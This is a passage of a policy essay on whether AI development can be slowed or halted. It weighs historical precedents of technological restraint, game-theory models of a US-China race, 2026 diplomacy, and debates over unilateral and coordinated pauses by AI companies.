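Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, so the comparison exaggerates how wrong the experts were. It is better to compare the number of states that built a bomb with the number that considered one. The political scientist Philipp Bleek counts roughly 30 that at least explored the option, ten of which built one. Fissile material was expensive, and inspectors could look for the plants that made it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries committed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States protected many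 of the countries that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and South Korea, and pressed them not to.

These measures restrained latecomers, but nobody stopped the United States or the Soviet Union from building nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear states all still have theirs, and SIPRI (2026) finds that states are relying on them more. After eight decades, nine states have nuclear weapons, which is a good result for a policy meant to slow the spread. But if, as MIRI believes, a single builder of superintelligence is enough to end civilization, a policy meant to stop it would fail by allowing even one.

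### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon requires no material as scarce as plutonium, because microbes can be grown. Scientists have also published much of what is known about the dangerous ones. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's full scale only from scientists who defected around the end of the Cold War. Without inspections, the convention restrained the United States, which had already decided to stop, but helped the Soviet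 Union hide its programme.

Even with that much money and staff, the work was slow. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), describes a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that had to produce an anthrax weapon developed elsewhere. The factory had the written procedures and some of the people who had developed them, but still needed years. She explains that living organisms react to small differences in handling, so methods that work in one laboratory often fail in another. The skills are also spread across a team and build up when colleagues stay together and talk freely, which is difficult in a secret programme.

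The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and no scruples. In the early 1990s it tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and in 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from a roof in Tokyo. Nobody fell ill, because they had used a strain meant for vaccines. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the failure to the cult's organisation as well as its science, since its leaders valued loyalty over competence and kept people from sharing what they knew. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people.

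Aum's failure is therefore no evidence about restraint, and it is little evidence about attackers who already have the skills. The FBI concluded that one experienced scientist at an army laboratory was responsible for the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Advice from AI may narrow the gap between such a person and a novice. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and others published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 44 per cent of difficult questions about laboratory problems, compared with 22 per cent for expert virologists. Written answers cannot replace hands-on practice, but working out why an experiment failed is a large part of what the scientists Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied learned from one another.

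### Restraint by scientists and by law

In July 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms and might create new pathogens. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. About 140 of them met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment, but still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The US government issued guidelines based on the agreement in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the dangers proved smaller than scientists had feared.

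The Asilomar moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is a good precedent for a conditional pause. A small profession stopped voluntarily, wrote rules and resumed after about seven months. But the pause required little sacrifice, because most of the scientists worked in universities on public money, there was hardly any biotechnology industry yet, and nobody had to give up the technology permanently.

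Human cloning has been held back for much longer. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned child. Dozens of countries forbid human cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it, so law cannot be the whole explanation. Most cloned embryos die and some of the survivors are unhealthy, so few parents want a cloned child, and a doctor who tried to produce one would face public disgust.

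Editing the genes of embryos is more tempting, because it might prevent disease. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Most of the profession condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent He to prison for three years. The rules did not prevent the births, but the punishment seems to have discouraged imitators. That may not last, since an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

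Scientists have called for restraint on mirror life before anyone knows how to build it. Many of the molecules in living cells come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that it could spread through people, animals and plants. They asked that nobody create one without strong evidence that it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards creating one and gave up that goal. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so their call has not yet been tested by a laboratory that could make one and wanted to.

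### The trouble with lists

Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts lists many more technologies that people have slowed or avoided out of caution, including geoengineering, recreational drugs and much medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Grace adds that useful inventions can stall even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces push technology forward less strongly than people think. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, reaches a similar view in *Paths Untaken* (2022), which draws heavily on military history.

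One obvious objection is that listing only the times restraint worked can make it look common. Some of Grace's entries are also doubtful. Nuclear power grew more slowly than it might have, but it supplies most of France's electricity. Grace wonders whether nuclear, biological and chemical weapons might not be useful, in which case avoiding them takes no restraint.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because technologies that nobody built leave little trace, while the ones that spread are easy to see. To measure how often restraint works, a researcher would have to pick technologies that were feasible, valuable and thought to be dangerous, without knowing what became of them, and then count how many were held back. Bleek's figures come close to this for nuclear weapons, where about two thirds of the states that considered a bomb ended up without one. Recent cases would be uncertain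 even in a careful count, because one made in October 2018 would have recorded germline editing as a complete success for restraint, a month before the first gene-edited babies were announced.

The lists are still enough to refute the claim that people build whatever they know how to build, since that takes only one clear exception, and human cloning looks like one. Estimating the odds that AI will be held back would require a systematic count of comparable cases.

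### If bombs were easy

Much of the success in holding back nuclear weapons came from the difficulty of making fissile material. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a history without that difficulty. In it, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

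In a thought experiment where nuclear weapons are easy to make, Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, the banned physicists will speculate about the reason until some of them work it out. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but they would probably be willing to do so only after a few cities had been destroyed.

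Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, whatever the consequences for themselves. At one in a million, the world's eight billion people would include 8,000 such people. If only 10,000 people had the necessary skills and materials, and they were no more violent than anyone else, the chance that even one of them would do it would be about one in a hundred. Scarcity of a necessary input can therefore prevent disaster without changing anyone's motives, but only while the scarcity lasts.

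Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, civilization becomes extremely likely to be devastated unless governments get much better at stopping small groups and at cooperating with each other. He leaves open whether this is true, but considers it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. One remedy the paper describes is for everyone to wear a camera around their neck, with AI used to analyze the footage. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known.

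The order in which technologies arrive matters even if all of them will arrive eventually. A vaccine against an engineered virus saves lives if it comes before the virus, but not if it comes ten years after. Bostrom therefore recommends holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. His example is a method of enriching uranium with lasers, which could slightly reduce the price of nuclear energy but also make bombs much easier to build.

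Another scenario in the same paper is closer to AI today. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom supposes that the calculations had instead shown a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. A scarce material gives no protection in this scenario, because the few who have it are the ones in the race. Frontier AI resembles this scenario as long as only a few companies have enough chips. If training became cheap enough for anyone, the danger would look more like Szilard's.

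### How AI compares

| Technology | Scarce input | Visibility | Commercial reward | Ease of copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Fissile material | Large plants, and tests that others can detect | Little | Every bomb needs more material |
| Biological weapons | Skilled teams | Low | Little | Microbes multiply, but skills do not |
| Cloning and editing humans | Skilled clinicians | Low until somebody announces a birth | Small so far | Every attempt needs skilled work |
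| Training a frontier model | AI chips | Large data centres, but research is easy to hide | Very large | Methods copy easily, chips do not |
| Running an open-weight model | Almost none | Very low | Large | Anyone can copy the file |

Training a frontier model most resembles making a nuclear weapon, because both need a scarce input and a large site. The resemblance is weakening, since better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability, while a bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material. AI is also harder to inspect, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one serving customers. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, but inspectors can measure how enriched its uranium is.

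AI differs from the technologies that were held back most in its commercial reward. Hardly anyone lost their living when scientists gave up cloning or the most dangerous DNA experiments, while investors have put tens of billions of dollars into Anthropic alone. Nuclear power is the best comparison here, because a large industry had an interest in it and public fear still slowed it down in many countries. But those countries could burn coal or gas instead, and they did not expect a rival with more reactors to dominate them.

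AI is also harder to uninvent than nuclear weapons because models can be copied. A country that built no new nuclear weapons for two generations might lose its weapons designers, but after a halt that long in AI, the old models would still be intact on thousands of computers, and people could use them to learn much of how they were made. People would still lose some of their practice in running huge clusters, but no one could rely on a long halt to erase the knowledge of how to build AI.

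None of these cases has all the features of AI. States gave up technologies they did not much want, could not easily make, or thought they could do without because an ally would protect them. There is no clear example of rival great powers giving up a technology that each expected to bring both enormous wealth and military dominance. Few such technologies have existed, so the lack of a precedent is only modest evidence that rivals could not give one up.

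The timing of the successful restraints may be more useful to people who want a halt. Biologists met at Asilomar before there was much of an industry to object, and scientists warned about mirror life before anyone could make it. Superintelligence does not exist yet either, so nobody would have to give up a working one. But companies already earn money from each step towards it, whereas nobody earned money from the early steps towards mirror bacteria.

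## Whether the United States and China would both hold back

China has the chips and know-how to build frontier models, though far fewer chips than the United States. The claim that development will continue no matter who abstains therefore depends heavily on what the Chinese government would choose to do. Chinese commentators also ask whether Washington would hold back. In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, points out that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

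### Two versions of the race

A simple game shows why that belief matters. Two countries each choose to race or to hold back. A safe world is worth 100 to a country that leads it, 70 if the two countries share it, and 20 if the rival leads it. A catastrophe is worth 0. A country that races alone takes the lead. If both race, each has an even chance of leading, so a safe world is worth 60 to each on average. Both countries face a risk of catastrophe unless both hold back. The table gives one country's average score at two levels of risk. All the figures are invented.

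| The country | Its rival | Score at a 10 per cent risk | Score at a 50 per cent risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds back | Holds back | 70 | 70 |
| Races | Holds back | 90 | 50 |
| Races | Races | 54 | 30 |
| Holds back | Races | 18 | 10 |

At a 10 per cent risk, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 90 rather than 70 if the rival holds back, and 54 rather than 18 if the rival races. The two countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 54, although each would have got 70 if both had held back.

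If the risk is 50 per cent, a country does best to hold back when its rival holds back (scoring 70 rather than 50) and to race when its rival races (30 rather than 10). This is an assurance game, the stag hunt that Carlsmith describes. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, and only the fear of falling behind makes them race. With these scores, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the risk passes 30 per cent.

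A government that sees the danger still needs some confidence that its rival will hold back. If it puts the probability of that at *t*, then at a 50 per cent risk holding back is worth 70*t* + 10(1 − *t*) and racing is worth 50*t* + 30(1 − *t*), so holding back is better if *t* is above one half. At a 40 per cent risk, *t* has to be above about 0.71.

Inspections give each side a reason to expect restraint from the other and reduce the gain from cheating. Suppose inspectors have a chance *v* of discovering a secret race early enough for the other country to join in without falling behind. At a 10 per cent risk, cheating is then worth 90(1 − *v*) + 54*v*, which falls below 70 when *v* is above about 0.56. Even governments that were not very worried about the risk could therefore keep an agreement if inspections were good enough.

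Without such inspections, fear on one side does not help much. If one government puts the risk at 50 per cent and the other at 10, the calmer one races anyway, so the frightened one races as well. Smith similarly argues that people who worry about AI need to make China properly scared too.

### What the two governments said and agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments began discussing AI well before 2026. According to Fudan University, their leaders agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold a dialogue, and officials held the first round in Geneva the following May. Later in 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue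 on AI* (2026) reported that when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

On 9 September, China's commerce ministry rejected American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. A spokesperson accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony" and threatened countermeasures, but also offered constructive discussions, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presented very similar words as the ministry's reply to Amodei's plan. But Amodei published the plan three days after the ministry spoke, so its statement is poor evidence of how Beijing regards a slowdown.

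The foreign ministry responded to the plan on 14 September, when its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). His remarks left open whether China would slow down if the United States did. The harsher phrase "Cold War playbook" came from an editorial in the state-backed Global Times, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Some Chinese officials do see dangers in AI. Castillo and Chan mention an article in which the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks.

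American leaders were at least as opposed to slowing down. On 13 September, Trump said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. According to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the companies to be accountable for what they build, but he also insisted on staying ahead of China.

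Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that lists two results: a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a channel through which the governments can contact each other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems that surpass humans. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. In China's account of the talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

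Relations over AI did not improve much afterwards. In October, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and China's commerce ministry declared its "resolute opposition", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day new American restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

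The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was the most specific result, but neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

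Even a detailed agreement of this kind would not slow AI development, because a country could keep a human in charge of every attack and still build more capable models as fast as it liked. The dialogue and the incident channel do not limit training or research either, so the summits did not test whether either government would give anything up.

They do suggest that China is not the only obstacle. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who took a more measured tone. A president who thinks the risk is small would prefer to keep going whether or not the other country held back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. However, Xi gave up little by sounding measured, and a country that is behind can gain from rules that restrain the country ahead. ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’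 talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both men had rebuffed the American companies' calls to slow down.

### Asking China to slow down while denying it chips

Amodei's three-step plan ends with trying to coordinate with China, but he also wants to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. He expects this to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called the combination contradictory in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert whom Qi quotes, predicted that no American company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running."

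Ma was too cynical about the companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their own work that autumn. But Ma also doubted that slowing down would become real policy, and so far has been right about the US government.

Suspicions like these matter even when they are unfair, because an assurance game depends on what each side believes about the other's motives. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) describes how analysts in Beijing explain American behaviour with balance sheets and opinion polls, and struggle to accept that people like Amodei believe what they write. If Chinese leaders think the American fear of AI is a pretence, they will expect the United States to race no matter what China does.

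Some Chinese AI developers already reason this way about American companies. Zhang quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who expects AI to take over his speciality soon. Liu wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models "would develop all the same", so he had no choice but to join the arms race. He especially doesn't want Anthropic, which makes much the same argument about China, to control the most advanced AI, and he considers cheap, open models a safeguard against that.

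Chip controls could also make mutual restraint less valuable to China. If both countries stopped while the United States was ahead and still controlled the supply of chips, China might score the result at 40 instead of 70. At a 50 per cent risk, China would then prefer to race while the United States held back, which would score 50, and it would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. It would prefer mutual restraint only if it put the risk above 60 per cent. However, a shortage of chips also makes China less likely to win by racing, which partly offsets this effect.

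For the United States, the controls make a slowdown more feasible, because a larger lead leaves more time for safety work. They also reduce the harm to the United States if it holds back and China does not. Suppose they raised the American score in that case from 10 to 25, at a 50 per cent risk, and changed nothing else. The United States could then hold back if it saw a one-in-five chance that China would do the same, where before it needed a one-in-two chance. The real gain would be smaller, because controls also improve America's chances of winning a race and so make racing more attractive.

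Controls therefore make it easier for the United States to slow down without China's agreement, but harder to get that agreement. Washington could offer to relax them in exchange for it, for example by licensing more chips for Chinese data centres that admit inspectors. The new chips would then stay where inspectors could see them. The offer will lose value to China as it makes more of its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, as they tried to build up their own supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

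### The "gift to China" objection

In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win the AI race by publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both routes. Leavy writes that China already leads in open models, and that people downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. Inspections and tests before release, Leavy argues, would make it harder for American companies to catch up.

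The point about open models has some merit, because tests that only American models had to pass would push users towards Chinese ones. But Chinese companies took the lead in open models before any such slowdown, so avoiding one would not remove that lead. The point about superintelligence does not apply if both countries keep to a limit, because it concerns one country slowing down alone, and by more than its lead. It also assumes that the first country to build superintelligence will control it, and without that control the country would gain nothing from being first.

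Other critics doubt that a lead in AI would let either country dominate the other for long. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead. One country might have the better model while the other has more robots and factories. Military drones need minerals, energy and trained engineers as well as software, and a lead in models may disappear with the next release. Bauschard accepts that a specific gap could be serious, for instance if China could launch cyberattacks on American weapons that the United States could not detect or counter.

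Bauschard also accuses Amodei of warning that AI may escape human control while assuming it would obey China. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI, and that they could dominate democracies militarily even if they avoided those risks.

If a lead is worth less than most people in the debate assume, both countries have less reason to race. Suppose leading a safe world is worth 80 instead of 100, and living in one that the rival leads is worth 60 instead of 20. The situation then stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of 12.5 per cent instead of 30. At a 50 per cent risk, a country would hold back if it saw at least a one-in-seven chance that its rival would too. But much depends on whether AI speeds up its own development, known as recursive self-improvement. If it does, a lead of a few months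 could grow into a large gap in capability before the follower can respond.

A very large lead could also be dangerous for the country that has it. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Amodei wants a wide lead so that the United States has room to slow down, but that lead could give China a reason to act before the slowdown began.

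### A limit that would cost both sides something

A government that intended to race could still agree to talks, so talks alone cannot show whether the two countries would hold back. A written limit would be a much better test if it stopped each country from doing something it could otherwise do and each could check that the other was complying.

How much a limit would restrict each country depends on its level. China's Horinger data centre could perform roughly 9 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, while the largest American runs may be several times bigger. A ceiling of 2 × 10^27 FLOP might therefore restrict only the Americans and show little about whether China would hold back. A ceiling of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would restrict both countries, though it would restrict the United States more. China would also have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and the United States would have to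 let Chinese inspectors into American ones.

The claim that rivals would keep going would be much stronger if China refused such a limit even with better access to chips, or accepted it and cheated. The claim would be much weaker if both countries kept to the limit for a year, though a longer halt with more at stake could still fail. If the United States refused, development would also continue, but American builders could not blame China for it.

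Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could start by agreeing on a written list of AI incidents that each government must report to the other. Reporting an accident at one of its own companies would embarrass either government, so a prompt report would be better evidence of good faith than another promise to talk.

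## Whether people who want AI stopped should work with its builders or oppose them

No government has agreed to a halt, so people who want one have to decide how to treat the companies that keep building AI. Some work at those companies or advise them, hoping to make AI safer in case the halt never comes. Some respect the staff but want the work to end. Others think anyone at the companies who understands the danger has a duty to quit and say why.

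### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) sorts the AI safety community into two camps. People in Camp A believe superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, China or weak regulation, and want their own company or country to build it first. People in Camp B want nobody to race to build it, because the result could be extinction, tyranny or a loss of human control.

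Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But none of the heads of the American frontier companies signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence when Tegmark invited them to. Tegmark also wrote that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments to binding standards. That claim is out of date, since Amodei asked for mandatory tests in 2026, though he still refuses to stop development.

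Several readers objected to the question in Tegmark's title. They feared that people assigned to a side would defend it instead of quietly changing their minds. One pointed to the United States, where doubts about human-caused climate change grew even as the evidence for it mounted. Others replied that most countries had avoided this, and that the conflict over AI existed whether or not anyone named it. They argued that if racing will kill everyone, people have to tell the racers to stop.

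Some people also fit neither camp because they want a halt but prepare for its failure. One reader called this middle position "fake", arguing that hardly anyone who claims it opposes racing when money or power is at stake. Another answered that Open Philanthropy funds both technical safety research and political work that could lead to agreements. The combination is at least coherent. Carlsmith distinguishes progress in making AI safe from "capability restraint", the ability to hold AI back when safety requires it, and argues for restraint while working at Anthropic.

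A forum post from September 2025, *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, urged safety researchers at AI companies who would prefer a ban to the present race to say so publicly, even if they kept their jobs. Legislators may find these researchers harder to dismiss than campaigners, because a ban could cost the researchers their income.

Some employees of AI companies stay quiet because they fear for their careers. Tegmark heard from an employee of a leading company who would have signed the 2025 statement if not for the professional consequences. He therefore invited employees to promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did. If ten people are each willing to sign only alongside nine others, none will go first, but all ten will sign if someone they trust collects their promises and publishes the names only when the list is complete.

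Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that he would not sign but encouraged any colleague who wanted to. He expected a prohibition to drive developers into secrecy and thought nobody could define superintelligence work separately from other AI research. He offered to talk to anyone worried about retaliation, though he conceded that nobody could give guarantees about the future. His reply shows that builders can respect their critics too. Other builders accept nearly everything the critics say about the danger but stay because they think it would be futile to stop while others continue.

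### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

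*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it a sham. He wrote that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such technology.

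The next day, Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was "correct". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to align a superintelligence. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about most of the facts but drew opposite conclusions about where to work. Stanciuc calls their situation a trap in which everyone seems to believe in the risk and nobody believes they can stop alone.

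Two current Anthropic employees and Senator Sanders also publicly agreed with Coxon. Sanders promised a bill, which he introduced later that month. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown.

### Alexander's Plan A and Plan C

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, mocked the idea that campaigners wanted anyone to stop alone. In his March 2026 dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause keeps proposing a treaty with China, and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause. The supporter insists that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and promises to criticise "just as hard" anyone who does.

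Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI's American organisation, believes every developer has a moral duty to stop advancing dangerous capabilities, whatever the others do. She also thinks an American pause would slow other countries, because they would have no new frontier research to imitate.

By the autumn, Alexander thought this attitude was spreading, and he attacked it in *Against SURA*. The letters stand for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, which sets out what SURA asks of those who take the alignment problem seriously:

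- Companies must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees should quit, even if they work on safety and think their employer is better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to keep racing.

Alexander's own first choice is Plan A, a global pause. People can work towards it by informing the public, educating politicians and developing ways to verify an agreement. Plan C covers what happens if no pause comes, when the outcome depends on the companies most worried about alignment. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, lays it out in four steps:

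1. The safety-minded companies race, to get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. There may be only one such company by then.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Alexander thinks that Plan A will probably fail, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C. If the most careful companies stopped and their most careful employees left, nobody could carry out Plan C. He also doubts that SURA would make a global pause more likely.

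An invented example shows how much this argument depends on Plan C's chance of success. Suppose Plan A has a 10 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 90 per cent chance of a good outcome. If it doesn't happen, Plan C is tried and succeeds with probability *c*. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.09 + 0.9*c*. Now suppose SURA raises the chance of Plan A to 15 per cent but lowers Plan C's chance of success by a tenth, to 0.9*c*. The overall chance becomes 0.135 + 0.765*c*, which is higher than before only if *c* is below one third.

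| Chance that Plan C works (*c*) | Good outcome without SURA | Good outcome with SURA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 per cent | 54 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 33 per cent | 39 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 18 per cent | 21 per cent |

People who agree about what SURA does should still reject it if they are optimistic about alignment and support it if they are pessimistic. Anyone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky loses almost nothing by damaging Plan C.

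Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is the need to prepare for Plan A's failure. But he disagrees about how much harm SURA would do. He expects reasonable forms of it to help even Plan C on balance, though he is unsure, and he thinks only extreme forms could do real harm. He also points out that different people can pursue different plans, so one researcher may quit and raise the alarm while another prepares for a world without a pause.

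Plan C's last step is weak because the leader has to know how far behind its rivals are. For GLM-5.2 alone, estimates of the gap differed by more than two months. Rivals also keep their newest models secret, which makes the gap easier to misjudge. A company that planned on six months of safety work but had only three and a half would have to release an unfinished system or let a less careful rival pass it.

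Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander about the danger of stopping alone. He adds that a company needs some market power as well as a lead to afford costly precautions. But he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes waiting much easier to defend. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, sponsored the post, though Decker says the sponsorship did not influence his views.

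### Pauses that a company can end

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks Alexander argued against too weak a version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he proposes that one company announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. The company would move the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If others did not follow, it could resume training.

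Because the company would be acting alone, it could define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, whereas an industry-wide pause would need a definition that fits every company. Irving would let the first company begin with its own definition and tighten it later in talks with others.

A company risks much less by pausing temporarily than by stopping permanently. Suppose it puts the chance of a good outcome at 67 per cent if everyone races and 90 per cent if everyone pauses. If it stops permanently and nobody follows, the chance falls to 60 per cent. If it pauses temporarily and nobody follows, it resumes somewhat behind its competitors, and the chance falls only to 65 per cent. The permanent stop is worthwhile if the others are at least 23 per cent likely to follow (7/30), and the temporary pause is worthwhile if they are at least 8 per cent likely to follow (2/25).

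Rival companies may be less likely to follow a temporary pause than a permanent stop. If they expect the leading company to resume in six weeks, they can use that time to catch up. A permanent stop is a stronger signal that the leading company believes its own warnings, but it leaves it with nothing to offer a rival that hesitates to follow.

A company that promises to pause only when the others do would avoid the risk of going first. David Krueger, an AI researcher quoted in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, wants company leaders to make this promise, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world. Alexander assumes that companies would agree to this more readily than to stopping alone. Irving doubts it because companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence. Managers know how to cancel a training run, but a conditional promise would require them to judge from such evidence whether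 their competitors had stopped.

Under *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a developer would pause some of its work whenever a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would learn of the discovery and pause related work. They would all resume once they had studied the danger, added precautions and met agreed safety thresholds.

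| Type of pause | What starts it | What ends it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral stop, as in SURA | The company's own decision | Nothing that rivals do | Rivals may simply take the lead |
| Irving's limited pause | The company's own decision | Rivals' failure to join | Rivals can wait for it to end |
| Krueger's conditional pause | Agreement by the others | A breach by one of them | Somebody has to judge who has really stopped |
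| *Coordinated Pausing* | A failed safety test | Agreed safety thresholds | A company may hide or dispute the result |

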